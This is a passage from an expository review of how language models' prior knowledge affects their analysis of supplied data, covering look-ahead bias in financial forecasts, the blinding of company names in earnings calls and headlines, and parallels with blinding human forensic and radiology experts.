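The best-supported guide to whether the prior helps or misleads is how much the supplied data leave open. In ciphers, rewritten mathematics problems and imitation riddles, the data settle the answer, and the prior pulled models away from it. These results do not all come from one laboratory or one type of model. In one exception, real names made models more accurate on Tighidet and colleagues' reasoning questions, even though the texts contained the information needed to answer them.

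A prior is also more likely to help when the right answer is typical. Llama's and o1's results on all three of Zhang and colleagues' tasks fit this pattern. The pattern is hard to apply in advance, because an analyst who knew whether the answer was typical would already know something about the answer. The search for overlooked drug targets is an exception, because the right answers there are unusual by definition.

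A subject's fame is a fairly good guide to how many facts a model has stored about it, though how useful a guide depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models stated about 600 people, places and other things with reference facts. GPT-5.4 produced 24 percent of the facts about the least famous group and 39 percent of those about the most famous, but its statements were about equally accurate for both, at 76 and 79 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, became more accurate as fame increased. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than a tenth of the facts about any group.

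Fame is a much less reliable guide to the answer itself. Famous mountains do tend to be tall, so a model that favors them will often be right about height. Favoring famous items may help more on ordinary questions than Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest, because they deliberately removed the connection between fame and size. It becomes a problem when fame has little to do with the quantity in question, or when researchers have studied some items only because others had.

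A model's record on published questions can make its prior look more useful than it is. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on problems with changed numbers but the same method of solution. Average scores fell only on problems from the AIME, a difficult and widely circulated American mathematics competition. When Gemini 3 Pro made the new versions, scores fell by 12.8 points on the 2024 competition and 6.9 on the 2025 one. Memorization is a likely cause, since older problems have had more time to spread through training data.

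These features are more informative about questions with one definite answer than about a ranking of genes, where the model has to weigh several figures against one another. None of these benchmarks tests whether the model's prior improves or worsens that judgment.

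## Predictions scored against later events

Financial forecasts come closer to that kind of judgment. A company's quarterly results contain hundreds of facts but not its future share price or credit rating, so a model has to weigh those facts to forecast either one. A researcher can give the model the same text with and without the company's name, then check both forecasts against what happened. Prices and ratings are public and dated, so the comparison can cover thousands of cases. Cuccarese's ranking of S&P 500 companies included both versions but had no later returns to score them against.

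### When the model has already read the outcome

Researchers usually test forecasting methods on old texts because they already know the outcomes. But a language model's training data may include those outcomes. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. If it were then given the loan headline and predicted a rise, that correct prediction would not be evidence that it can forecast.

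This is *look-ahead bias*, in which a model is more accurate on past events because it learned their outcomes in training. Gao and colleagues estimated the model's recall of a day's price movement by adding its probabilities for "up" and "down" and leaving out "unknown". This sum averaged well above zero for the years in the training data, which end in December 2023, and almost zero for 2024. The model's reading of a headline predicted the next day's return better when estimated recall was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in recall increased the effect of the forecast by about a third, but the link disappeared in data from 2024, so the accuracy gained from recall would not carry over to predictions of future returns.

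Telling a model to ignore what it knows is unreliable. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, on US economic growth. Its standing instructions were to use nothing from after 2010. For the later quarters it answered, it still judged correctly 98 percent of the time whether growth exceeded 2.5 percent, compared with 40 percent for quarters after its real cutoff. When the question itself repeated the restriction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and answered correctly for 69 percent of the rest. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that these answers cannot show how well the model would have forecast without the memory. Right and wrong answers may both come from analysis, but the model may also have recalled a right answer or given a wrong one to imitate an uninformed forecaster.

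Texts from after the knowledge cutoff avoid this problem, because their outcomes had not happened when training ended. The model can still draw on older knowledge, such as a company's history of debt. A real forecaster could use that part of the prior, so post-cutoff texts are a fair test of whether it helps.

Such texts are scarce, though, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that a small sample may not be enough to distinguish memory from skill. The cutoff can also be uncertain. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) note in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* that developers often keep their training data secret. When they do, researchers can't verify that a model released after an event wasn't trained on text about it.

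### Headlines with the names replaced

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) ran an early version of the test on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used 129,431 headlines from the web and 181,908 from the news agency Thomson Reuters. Software replaced each company's name and best-known products with "Blahblahblah". The model then classified each headline as good or bad for the share price, or as uncertain.

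A simulated portfolio bought shares with good news, bet against shares with bad news, and held each position for a day. It ignored trading costs because the aim was to compare the two versions of the headlines. The table gives average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

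| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names replaced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Within training data (2015 to September 2021) | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Within training data (2015 to September 2021) | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web | After training data (October 2021 to 2022) | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After training data (October 2021 to 2022) | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

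Within the training period, hiding the names should have removed an unfair advantage and lowered the returns. Instead, the returns rose. Glasserman and Lin explain this with a second influence, the *distraction effect*, which covers every way a company's name changes the answer apart from specific memory of what happened next. For example, a model might treat a routine notice of Google's next earnings report as good news because Google generally did well that year. The distraction effect could help or harm, and they inferred which by subtraction:

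return with names − return without names = look-ahead bias + distraction effect

For the web headlines, the left side is 25.1 − 31.0, or −5.9. Remembering the next day's price should only help, so look-ahead bias is zero or more, and the distraction effect must be −5.9 or lower. If memory added 2 basis points a day, distraction subtracted 7.9. This calculation counts any other effect of the replacement as distraction. The specific word "Blahblahblah" probably did not cause the difference, because other random strings gave similar results.

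A prediction's score can depend on the period over which it is judged. When Pfizer agreed to buy its rival Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the headline bad for Allergan's shares when the company's name was visible and good when it was hidden. The shares rose 6 percent in the next trading period, so the answer with the name hidden was correct. Six months later the deal collapsed and the shares fell 15 percent. Glasserman and Lin suggest that the model may have learned of the collapse in training. If so, its memory was accurate but covered a longer period than the question did.

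They also blame a kind of overconfidence, because some of the largest losses came when the named version gave a wrong verdict and the blinded version stayed neutral. But their counts show that when only the named version gave a verdict, it was right about as often as it was wrong. Within the training period, it was right and the blinded version neutral for 1.69 percent of the web headlines, and wrong and the blinded version neutral for 1.70 percent. For Thomson Reuters, the figures were 5.17 and 4.99 percent, and the average gain was about as large as the average loss. In these cases, names made the model more likely to give a verdict without making the verdict reliable. The daily portfolios weight headlines differently, so the counts don't overturn the main result, but they leave it unclear how the names hurt performance.

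Glasserman and Lin conclude that the harm was greatest for large companies, which training text mentions most. The Thomson Reuters headlines covered only S&P 500 companies, and hiding their names gave a significant advantage within the training period and a nearly significant one afterwards. The web headlines covered many smaller companies, and for these, showing the names did better after the training period. However, the comparison between the two collections is mixed. Within the training period, hiding names gave a larger advantage for the web headlines (5.9 basis points against 3.1), but the returns varied more from day to day.

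### Earnings calls from after the cutoff

In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025, since revised), Wu, Yang and colleagues ran their main test entirely on texts from after October 2023, the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4o-mini. They used 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors. The calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024. The model estimated from each transcript the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating, and the researchers compared these estimates with actual downgrades over the following twelve months.

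They blinded each transcript in two ways. In one version, software replaced names and other specific details with placeholders such as "ORG_1". In the other, a language model masked the details, and a separate check tested whether a model could still identify the company or date. If it could, the masking model reworded the text and, if necessary, masked more of it, for up to three rounds.

| Version of the transcript | Companies GPT-4o-mini could identify | Coefficient when used alone | Coefficient when used with the raw score |
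|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Names visible | 0.061 | – |
| Placeholders inserted by software | 66.9% | 0.047 | −0.012 |
| Masked and reworded by a model | 9.0% | 0.049 | −0.007 |

A raw score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade, after the researchers controlled for measures such as debt and profitability. The blinded scores still predicted downgrades, but less well, with a corresponding increase of 4.7 or 4.9 points.

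The last column comes from regressions that included both a blinded score and the raw score. The raw score remained predictive, but neither blinded coefficient was distinguishable from zero, so an analyst who already had the raw score would have gained no detectable information from either blinded score.

Wu and colleagues also looked for look-ahead bias by adding calls from the year before the cutoff. If memory had been helping, the raw score should have predicted downgrades better in that year, but it did not. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of memory on the earlier calls, but such an effect would hardly matter for the main result, because the raw score's advantage also appears in calls whose outcomes came after training.

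GPT-4o and o3-mini, two other OpenAI models, gave the same ordering, as did tests that predicted share-price volatility, investment, sales growth and growth in value added. The loss was smaller when the outcome was the share-price reaction to the call. The coefficient fell from 2.49 to 2.33 with either kind of blinding, and the blinded scores kept some independent value.

### Missing numbers as well as missing names

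The fall from 0.061 to 0.047 combines the effects of losing data and losing the prior, so it doesn't show that the model predicted better because it knew the companies. Besides names, the blinding software replaced dates, amounts of money, percentages and other numbers, and altogether it removed about 19 percent of the text. The numbers are data supplied to the model, like the hidden prices in the benchmark question about the euro.

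The re-identification rates also suggest that hiding the company's identity doesn't fully explain the loss. GPT-4o-mini could still name two-thirds of the companies behind the software's placeholders, but only one in eleven after the masking and rewording. If the loss had come mainly from not knowing the company, the version with placeholders should have predicted much better than the masked and reworded one, but it predicted slightly worse. This isn't decisive, because a model that can name a company when asked may not use that knowledge when it scores a transcript.

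Wu and colleagues tested the contents more directly by leaving one category of detail visible and replacing the rest with placeholders.

| What remained visible | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.061 |
| Numbers and dates | 0.058 |
| People and organisations | 0.058 |
| Products, events and laws | 0.051 |
| Places | 0.049 |
| None of these | 0.047 |

Restoring only the numbers recovered 0.011 of the 0.014 lost from the coefficient, and restoring only the names of people and organisations recovered the same amount. Together these gains exceed the whole loss, so unless chance inflated them, the numbers and names must provide some of the same information.

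The version that kept the numbers is closest to Cuccarese's way of blinding a table, which also hides names but leaves the figures. Its coefficient was only 0.003 below the raw text's, although the raw score still added information when the researchers used both. This suggests that hiding names loses much less information when the numbers stay.

The version that kept people and organisations comes closest to isolating the prior, because a company's name alone reveals little about its finances. Restoring these names raised the coefficient from 0.047 to 0.058, which is good evidence that the prior helped the model predict events absent from its training data. The prior doesn't account for the whole increase, because the category also includes regulators and other organisations that executives mention in the call, and those mentions are supplied data.

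A company's name can also change how a model interprets the data, as the toy firm's did. Wu and colleagues note that 10,000 layoffs are a bad sign at a retailer close to bankruptcy but may show disciplined management at a profitable technology company.

To see how the assessments changed, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to score ten factors that S&P considers in its ratings, such as liquidity and competitive position, and to support each score with an exact quotation. In some cases, blinding made a reason disappear or led the model to quote a different passage, which they call *evidence displacement*. In others, the model quoted the same passage but scored it differently, which they call *interpretive distortion*. For competitive position, only about a third of the quotations came from the same passage after blinding. Where both versions gave a score for a factor, the blinded score was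 usually more pessimistic.

The loss attributed to each change depends on which one the calculation introduces first, as with the toy company's two effects, so the researchers averaged over both orders. Evidence displacement accounted for about 41 percent of the lost predictive power, and changed readings of the same passage accounted for about 59 percent. The split was almost the same for both kinds of blinding. These shares rest on the assumption that the quotations show what the model relied on, which Khan and Bhuyan's experiments with citations give reason to doubt. Some quotations might also change if the model read the same transcript twice.

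### The dispute over the difference

Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) developed repeated masking and rewording, which they call entity neutering, and tested it on more than 500,000 financial news articles. Among articles that a separate model could no longer identify, the raw and blinded versions received the same sentiment more than 90 percent of the time and predicted returns about equally well. Engelberg and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues reply that it can also reflect lost information.

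The two positions are easier to compare if the difference is split into parts, much like the fall in a benchmark score:

raw accuracy − blinded accuracy = look-ahead bias + lost information − harm from distraction

Here, lost information means anything useful that blinding removed, whether from the data or the prior. If distraction does no harm, the difference is an upper bound on the look-ahead bias. The result from the earnings calls is consistent with this, but it shows that the bound can be very loose, because the raw text kept its advantage where look-ahead bias should be zero. A researcher who saw the same difference in older texts might wrongly conclude that blinding had removed a bias of that size.

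Glasserman and Lin's results are a bigger problem for the bound. For their headlines from the training period, the difference was negative. Look-ahead bias as they define it can't be negative, so it must have been larger than the difference. If their inference about distraction is right, the difference is not an upper bound on look-ahead bias for those headlines.

The bound also fails if the model identifies a company despite the blinding, because memory can then inflate both scores. Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied the masking method of Engelberg and colleagues to earnings calls from 2006 to 2023 and asked GPT-4o to identify the companies. It correctly identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66 percent of calls by large companies and in 31 percent of calls by small ones. From one transcript without names, numbers, places or dates, it correctly identified the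 furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

These rates are far above the 9.0 percent in Wu and colleagues' test of a similar method. The transcripts, guessing model and masking details all differed, so a low rate in one test is only weak evidence that the rate will be low in another. Short texts reveal less about which company they describe. Given single masked headlines about the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5 percent of the time, barely above the 7.0 percent it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines.

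More recent models can still recognise companies from masked news. Dehkordi and colleagues asked three commercial models to choose the right company from four in the same sector, and the models chose correctly in 62 to 74 percent of cases, against a baseline of 28 percent.

Re-identification tests can prove that blinding has failed but not that it has worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model unable to name a company may still identify its industry or the economic conditions of the time, and recall what happened next. Removing those clues may leave too little to forecast from. In their example, "a company reported weak demand" is too vague to be useful, but adding that it makes smartphones and that demand fell in China in late 2018 identifies Apple.

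### The anonymization gap

The coefficients describe thousands of transcripts together. For a single document, Wu and colleagues propose the *anonymization gap*. Let R be the raw score and A the blinded score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them across all the documents. Then

gap = |A/ρ − R|

Dividing by ρ adjusts for blinded scores being, on average, less extreme than raw scores. In the downgrade study, ρ was about 0.9, so a transcript with a raw score of 1 has an expected blinded score of 0.9. If its blinded score is 0.9, the gap is zero, and if it is 0.45, the gap is 0.5. An analyst can calculate the gap from the two sets of scores alone, without knowing what happened to the companies.

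Blinded scores predicted downgrades less well when the gap was large. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap reduced the blinded score's coefficient by about 37 percent for transcripts with placeholders and 24 percent for reworded ones. The pattern also held when the researchers used only calls from after the cutoff, so the loss of remembered outcomes is unlikely to explain it.

It is tempting to treat a large gap as a sign that blinding has caused an error. That reading assumes that the blinded score contains nothing useful beyond what the raw score already provides. Any departure of A/ρ from R is then noise. If the noise is also symmetric around zero and unrelated to R, the blinded score's coefficient among documents with gap g is

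β / [ρ(1 + g²)]

where β is the raw score's coefficient. A gap of 1 therefore halves the blinded score's coefficient compared with a gap of zero.

But the gap between the raw and blinded scores, like any difference between two outputs, doesn't show which one is wrong. When two equally careful analysts estimate the same company's risk, both are likely to be less reliable than usual where they disagree most. If the two scores were like those analysts, the blinded score would still predict worse at large gaps, even though removing the names caused no more error than showing them.

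The evidence for attributing a gap to error in the blinded score comes from the regressions that included both scores, which required a year of actual downgrades. For share-price reactions, the blinded score retained some value of its own, so the assumption held only roughly. In Glasserman and Lin's older headlines, hiding names improved the returns, so a large gap might well have marked cases where the named version was wrong. An analyst with a table of untested genes could calculate a gap for each one but would have no outcomes to check the assumption against.

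### Why the 2023 and 2025 results differ

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The one clearly significant advantage of hiding names in Glasserman and Lin's portfolios came from the training period, while Wu and colleagues' main results come from after the cutoff. In 2023, outside the training period, the portfolios based on web headlines earned more with names and those based on Thomson Reuters headlines earned more without them, but either difference could be due to chance.

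Text length can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also tested 52,716 headlines from after the cutoff, and the raw versions again predicted returns better. The advantage was small when they used each score alone. When they combined the two, the coefficient was 0.31 for the raw score and 0.13 for the blinded one.

Any other explanation for the difference between the studies is conjecture, but one likely factor is how much information each method hid. Glasserman and Lin replaced only the names of the company and its products, so a headline about a 20 percent fall in profit kept its figure. Wu and colleagues removed such figures too, which would make blinding look more harmful even if the names had the same effect in both studies.

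GPT-4o-mini might also be better than GPT-3.5 at using background knowledge without letting it override the text. Running both methods with both models on the same post-cutoff headlines would help separate these two explanations.

Whether a prior helps may also depend on the outcome being forecast. A share price already reflects a company's reputation, so knowing that reputation may add little to a forecast of the next day's return. A credit rating depends more on the company's lasting condition, which an informed reader can probably judge better. If this is right, the same prior in the same model could improve a forecast of credit ratings but distract from a forecast of returns.

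### Large changes in trades, small changes in returns

Some newer tests let models trade. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models prices and trading volumes for large Chinese companies, but no news or company accounts. When the tickers were visible, the model Step-3.5-Flash described one stock as a "defensive blue-chip" and decided to buy more, although nothing in the data described the company's business. When the tickers were hidden but the numbers were the same, it made no trades in any of the 25 trials.

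In another version, the model could look up more market data before trading. Hiding tickers and dates shifted its stated reasons from well-known companies to patterns in the figures, but had little effect on its median return, which was −2.11 percent with identifiers shown and −1.83 percent with them hidden. When the researchers instead supplied a fixed table of candidate stocks, the returns were −3.61 and −3.76 percent, respectively.

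Returns measure judgment only roughly, however. Zhu and colleagues broke down the blinded returns of ten models and found that most of the gains and losses came from movements in the whole market or in broad types of shares. The models' choices of particular companies added little or reduced returns. Two versions could therefore earn similar returns even if one chose companies somewhat better.

The choice of outcome can also decide whether a forecast looks useful. Dehkordi and colleagues tested models on masked company news from 2026, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The commercial models' readings of the morning's news correlated weakly but consistently (about 0.075) with price changes between the previous close and the market's opening. They had almost no correlation with price changes after the opening, the only changes that someone trading at the opening price could profit from.

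Even a good record on later events may not last. The researchers also trained their own model, whose readings correlated at 0.065 with the day's price changes in the last quarter of 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, the correlation fell to 0.020, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

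## Human experts who see or do not see the case information

Cuccarese's rule of thumb is to blind a model wherever one would blind a human analyst, but people disagree about when to blind human analysts. Radiologists read scans with or without the patient's medical history, and fingerprint examiners compare prints with or without knowing that the suspect has confessed. In both fields, researchers can use cases with known answers to measure how the extra information affects accuracy. Forensic scientists also ask how an expert's answer will combine with the other evidence in a trial, a question that was not relevant to the finance and benchmark studies.

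Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, argues for blinding forensic scientists. Thompson collected notes that DNA analysts wrote as they worked. One analyst in Virginia wrote that detectives suspected a man, S., of other rapes and added, "Need this case to put S. away". Forensic scientists often told Thompson that a person of integrity can set such knowledge aside, but psychologists have found that people are poor judges of what influences them. In one experiment, people tended to prefer whichever pair of socks lay furthest to the right, but they denied that its position mattered and credited its quality.

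Models have a similar problem. GPT-4o kept using its memory of later economic growth after Lopez-Lira and colleagues told it not to, and a model's account of its sources can be wrong. For both human experts and models, withholding the information is more reliable than asking them to ignore it.

Blinding a model differs somewhat from blinding a person. A laboratory can make sure that an examiner never hears about a confession, but a model already has its prior when the task begins. Replacing a name with a code removes only the name that would trigger a stored fact, and distinctive figures may trigger it anyway. The laboratory also knows exactly what it withheld, because the confession is in the case file, whereas nobody can list everything a model associates with KRAS.

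Models are easier to study than human experts in one way, because a model can analyse the same table in two fresh sessions without remembering the first analysis. People remember, so researchers who want a radiologist to read the same scan twice usually wait weeks or months between readings.

### Medical tests read with and without the patient's history

Thompson asks whether specialists who interpret medical tests do better when they know the rest of the case, and answers "a resounding no". In the main example, a study of experts reading ultrasound images of the heart, those who also knew the patient's history, symptoms and other test results reported disease in healthy patients much more often.

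The systematic review *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) found 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with clinical information and without it. Clinical information made the readers more accurate overall and did not significantly reduce accuracy in any study. The improvement was smaller in the ten studies that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible invented information, perhaps because the invented details pointed more directly to the answer.

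Stempniak's *Having a patient's detailed clinical history improves radiologists' diagnostic imaging interpretation* describes a later Australian review, in which Yapp and colleagues examined 22 studies. Knowing the history improved every reported measure of performance in 15 of them and made performance worse in one. But the more recent studies, which also considered where an abnormality was and whether an image contained several, found no significant overall change. Readers in those studies detected more of the real abnormalities but also raised more false alarms.

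The improvement is modest in the studies that report its size. McNeil (1983) had four readers interpret 89 CT scans of the head, first knowing only the patient's age and sex and then, several weeks later, with the full neurological history. With the history, their chance of rating a randomly chosen abnormal scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one rose from 94.4 to 97.7 percent. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 test in which the average accuracy of five experienced radiologists rose from 77 to 80 percent.

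The reviews are stronger evidence on average accuracy than Thompson's examples, because the reviewers searched for every eligible study. Thompson's medical references date from 1963 to 1986 and do not include Loy and Irwig's review. Still, Thompson's concern about false alarms can be valid even if accuracy improves. In the hypothetical figures below, a radiologist reads 200 scans, half of them from patients with a disease.

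| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients reported as diseased | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Healthy patients reported as diseased | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct reports | 160 of 200 | 165 of 200 |
| How many times likelier a report of disease is if the patient has it | 7 | 4.25 |

A radiologist who sees the patient's history is right more often, but a report of disease is then weaker evidence that the patient has it. A report of no disease is stronger evidence, because the radiologist misses fewer cases. Whether a report written with the history is better depends on how the doctor who receives it will use it.

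The kind of information also matters. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* includes a 1988 study of subtle fractures in which readers were significantly more accurate when the history specified where on the limb to look. In a 1990 study of chest X-rays, the history made no significant difference, although readers took an average of 6.5 seconds longer. A location directs the reader's attention, but the evidence for the fracture still comes from the image. A company's name may similarly direct a model to particular passages, since GPT-4o-mini sometimes cited different parts of an earnings call when Wu and colleagues hid the names.

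Suggesting a diagnosis comes closer to telling the reader the answer. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), correct suggestions helped readers find abnormalities, and plausible but wrong ones caused very few false alarms. These readers evidently checked the suggestions against the image. The fingerprint studies below show that people do not always do this.

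### Fingerprints and faces

Stevenage and Bennett (2017), in *A biased opinion*, gave 48 students up to 20 minutes of training in fingerprint comparison, then showed each of them 72 pairs of prints. In half the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. With each pair, the students saw an invented DNA test result for the suspect, which was a match, a non-match, or unclear. Half the students had unlimited time and the others saw each pair for two seconds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

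| Prints and viewing time | DNA match | DNA unclear | No DNA match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, unlimited time | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Same finger, two seconds | 83 | 82 | 74 |
| Different fingers, unlimited time | 73 | 81 | 82 |
| Different fingers, two seconds | 65 | 64 | 80 |

Misleading DNA results significantly lowered accuracy in two of the four rows, from 82 to 74 percent and from 81 to 73 percent. Correct DNA results significantly raised accuracy only in the row where the students had been doing worst, from 64 to 80 percent.

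Across all four rows, the students were right 83 percent of the time with a correct DNA result, 79 percent with an unclear one and 74 percent with a misleading one. By Kawada and Kellis's threshold for when a model benefits from a source, DNA results would help such students if more than about 55 percent of the results were correct. Exactly half of the definite results in the experiment were correct, but real DNA tests are far more reliable. If 95 percent were correct, the students' accuracy would rise from 79 to about 83 percent, but a student who ignored the prints and repeated the DNA result would be right 95 percent of the time.

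Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found a similar pattern with faces. They showed 195 people short security-camera clips, each followed by a photograph, and asked whether both showed the same man. Before some photographs, they told participants what a "super-recognizer", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had supposedly decided. Participants were right about 83.4 percent of the time after a correct hint, 80.5 percent with no hint and 75.5 percent after a wrong one. Half the hints were wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the hints had no significant overall effect on accuracy. People who scored higher on a separate test of face memory were just as easily influenced.

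Working examiners can be influenced too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Stevenage and Bennett explain that the added information always contradicted the examiner's earlier judgment, which the experimenters treated as correct. The experiment could therefore show whether the information made judgments worse, but not whether it could make them better, much like the tests that give a model only false documents. They also cite a study of 70 experts that found no clear effect from telling them how serious the crime was, although critics doubted that all the experts had noticed it.

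### The criminalist's paradox

Thompson's main argument for blinding holds even if context makes examiners more accurate. An examiner might be unable to decide whether a smudged print from a crime scene belongs to the suspect, then learn that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and report a match. Since most confessions are true, the examiner is now more likely to be right. But the court already has the confession, and it wanted the fingerprint evidence as a separate check. Thompson calls this the *criminalist's paradox*, because an examiner who uses the rest of the case to get the right answer can make it harder for the court to get the right answer.

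Statisticians measure the strength of a reported match with a likelihood ratio:

strength = P(match reported | same person) / P(match reported | different people)

Suppose an examiner recognises every true match and wrongly reports a match for 1 in 10,000 pairs from different people. A reported match is then 10,000 times more likely if the prints come from the same person than if they come from different people. If hearing about confessions raises the false positive rate to 2 in 10,000, the ratio falls to 5,000, so the evidence loses half its strength. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the ratio to 1,000, a loss of 90 percent.

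The loss is smaller if the examiner also recognises more true matches. If the share of true matches recognised rises from 80 to 96 percent while the false positive rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the ratio falls from 8,000 to 4,800, a loss of 40 percent. In the extreme case, an examiner might report a match after every confession. If 95 percent of confessions were true, 95 percent of those reports would be right, but the court would learn nothing from them that it did not already know from the confessions.

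This can lead to wrong verdicts. Suppose a DNA test is right 95 percent of the time and a fingerprint examiner who hasn't seen the result is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Their errors are independent, and the court convicts only when both report a match. The court then convicts 1 percent of innocent defendants (5 percent of 20 percent). If the examiner instead repeats the DNA result, the examiner's accuracy rises to 95 percent, but the court convicts 5 percent of innocent defendants.

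The court also convicts 95 percent of the guilty instead of 76 percent. Some people might accept that trade, but a court could have made it openly by relying on the DNA test alone. Instead, the court believes it has two independent reports when it has only one.

Thompson describes a real case in which two pieces of evidence were less independent than they looked. A jury wrongly convicted Josiah Sutton of rape based on the victim's identification of him and a DNA analyst's report that a mixed sample might contain his DNA. The analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing ruled Sutton out. Thompson suggests that each piece of evidence had helped support the other.

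It is hard to measure how often this changes verdicts. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, write that nobody has tested the effect on real verdicts and that doing so may be impossible, partly because it is hard to establish which verdicts were correct. They cite a simulation by Cuéllar, Mauro and Luby (2022) to support the claim that irrelevant information in forensic work can harm verdicts. A simulation can show that the harm follows from its assumptions, but not how common the harm is in court.

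### The case for letting examiners use context

Curley, Munro and Lages (2020), in *An inconvenient truth*, object that researchers have often assumed, rather than shown under realistic conditions, that bias makes examiners less accurate. They point to a systematic review in which 13 of the 21 studies of practitioners had fewer than 25 participants. They also argue that bias may even improve accuracy in some situations.

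Curley and Munro, in the Open University's *CSI*, argue that information that leads an examiner toward reporting a match will often lead to the correct answer, because the prints that police submit are more likely than not to belong to the suspect. This is a sound argument about accuracy, but if 80 percent of submitted prints belonged to the suspect, an examiner could be right 80 percent of the time by reporting a match in every case without looking at the prints. Curley and Munro also acknowledge that jurors may treat a confession and a fingerprint match as independent when one influenced the other.

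In *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones*, Kukucka (2020) replies that bias should not be judged by accuracy. Someone with no training could get a respectable score by copying DNA results, but calling that person a fingerprint expert would be absurd. Kukucka argues that irrelevant information is a problem even when it leads to the right answer, because it creates "the illusion of corroboration".

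Both sides cite Stevenage and Bennett's experiment as showing that a DNA match made people more accurate on matching prints. But the experiment found a significant improvement only on non-matching prints that the students saw for two seconds. Kukucka also wrongly describes the students as examiners. These mistakes make the evidence that context helps look broader than it is, but they do not affect the argument about independence.

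The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In their *Author response* (2020), Curley, Munro and Lages say that they do not endorse the use of irrelevant information in forensic decisions, but they think researchers should study harmless or helpful biases in more detail and that it is hard to say which information is irrelevant. Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, also wants to settle what counts as irrelevant before discussing how to limit examiners' exposure to it. The two sides still disagree mainly about how often context improves accuracy and which information counts as irrelevant. Better experiments could answer the first question, but even a large gain in accuracy would not make an examiner's report independent.

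### Counting a remembered fact twice

An analyst who combines a model's output with other evidence is in the same position as the court. Suppose the figures in a table favor a gene as a drug target by 5 to 1, meaning that they are five times likelier if the gene is a good target than if it isn't. A fact that the model remembers, such as the existence of drugs against the gene, favors it by 4 to 1. If the figures and the fact are independent given whether the target is good, the odds multiply:

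final odds = starting odds × strength of the figures × strength of the fact

With even starting odds, the correct odds are 1 × 5 × 4, or 20 to 1. A model that is given the name and combines everything perfectly produces this answer. The analyst then reads about the same drugs in a review article and multiplies by 4 again, which gives 80 to 1. The implied chance that the gene is a bad target drops from about 1 in 21 to 1 in 81, although the analyst has learned nothing new. Given the blinded output of 5 to 1, the same analyst would have reached the correct 20 to 1.

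The error grows when a model analyses several datasets separately, as a drug-discovery system might. Suppose three independent datasets favor the gene by 5 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. Combined with the fact about the drugs, which favors it by 4 to 1, they should give 120 to 1. If the model is given the gene's name each time and includes the fact in all three answers, multiplying the answers gives 1,920 to 1. Multiplying three blinded answers gives 30 to 1, and counting the fact once then gives the correct 120 to 1.

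A measurement of prior influence is useful here even though it doesn't show whether the fact is true. If the blinded output is 5 to 1 and the unblinded output is 20 to 1, the analyst can see that the name multiplied the odds by 4. The next step depends on the source of that increase. If it came from the drugs, the analyst should not count them again and should stay at 20 to 1. If it came from an unrelated and equally sound fact, 80 to 1 is correct. If the model remembered something false, the analyst should return to the 5 to 1 from the figures and add only what the review supports.

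Real models rarely give such clear odds. A ranking shows that a gene moved from fifth to first but not how much evidence the move represents, so an analyst can't divide that evidence out. The stated reason may help identify the fact, as with KRAS, but it may not be why the gene moved.

### The principle of total evidence

Blinding seems to conflict with the *principle of total evidence*, a widely accepted rule that anyone drawing a conclusion about a hypothesis should consider all the available relevant evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the example of a judge, whom everyone would criticise for ignoring relevant facts when deciding how likely a defendant is to be guilty.

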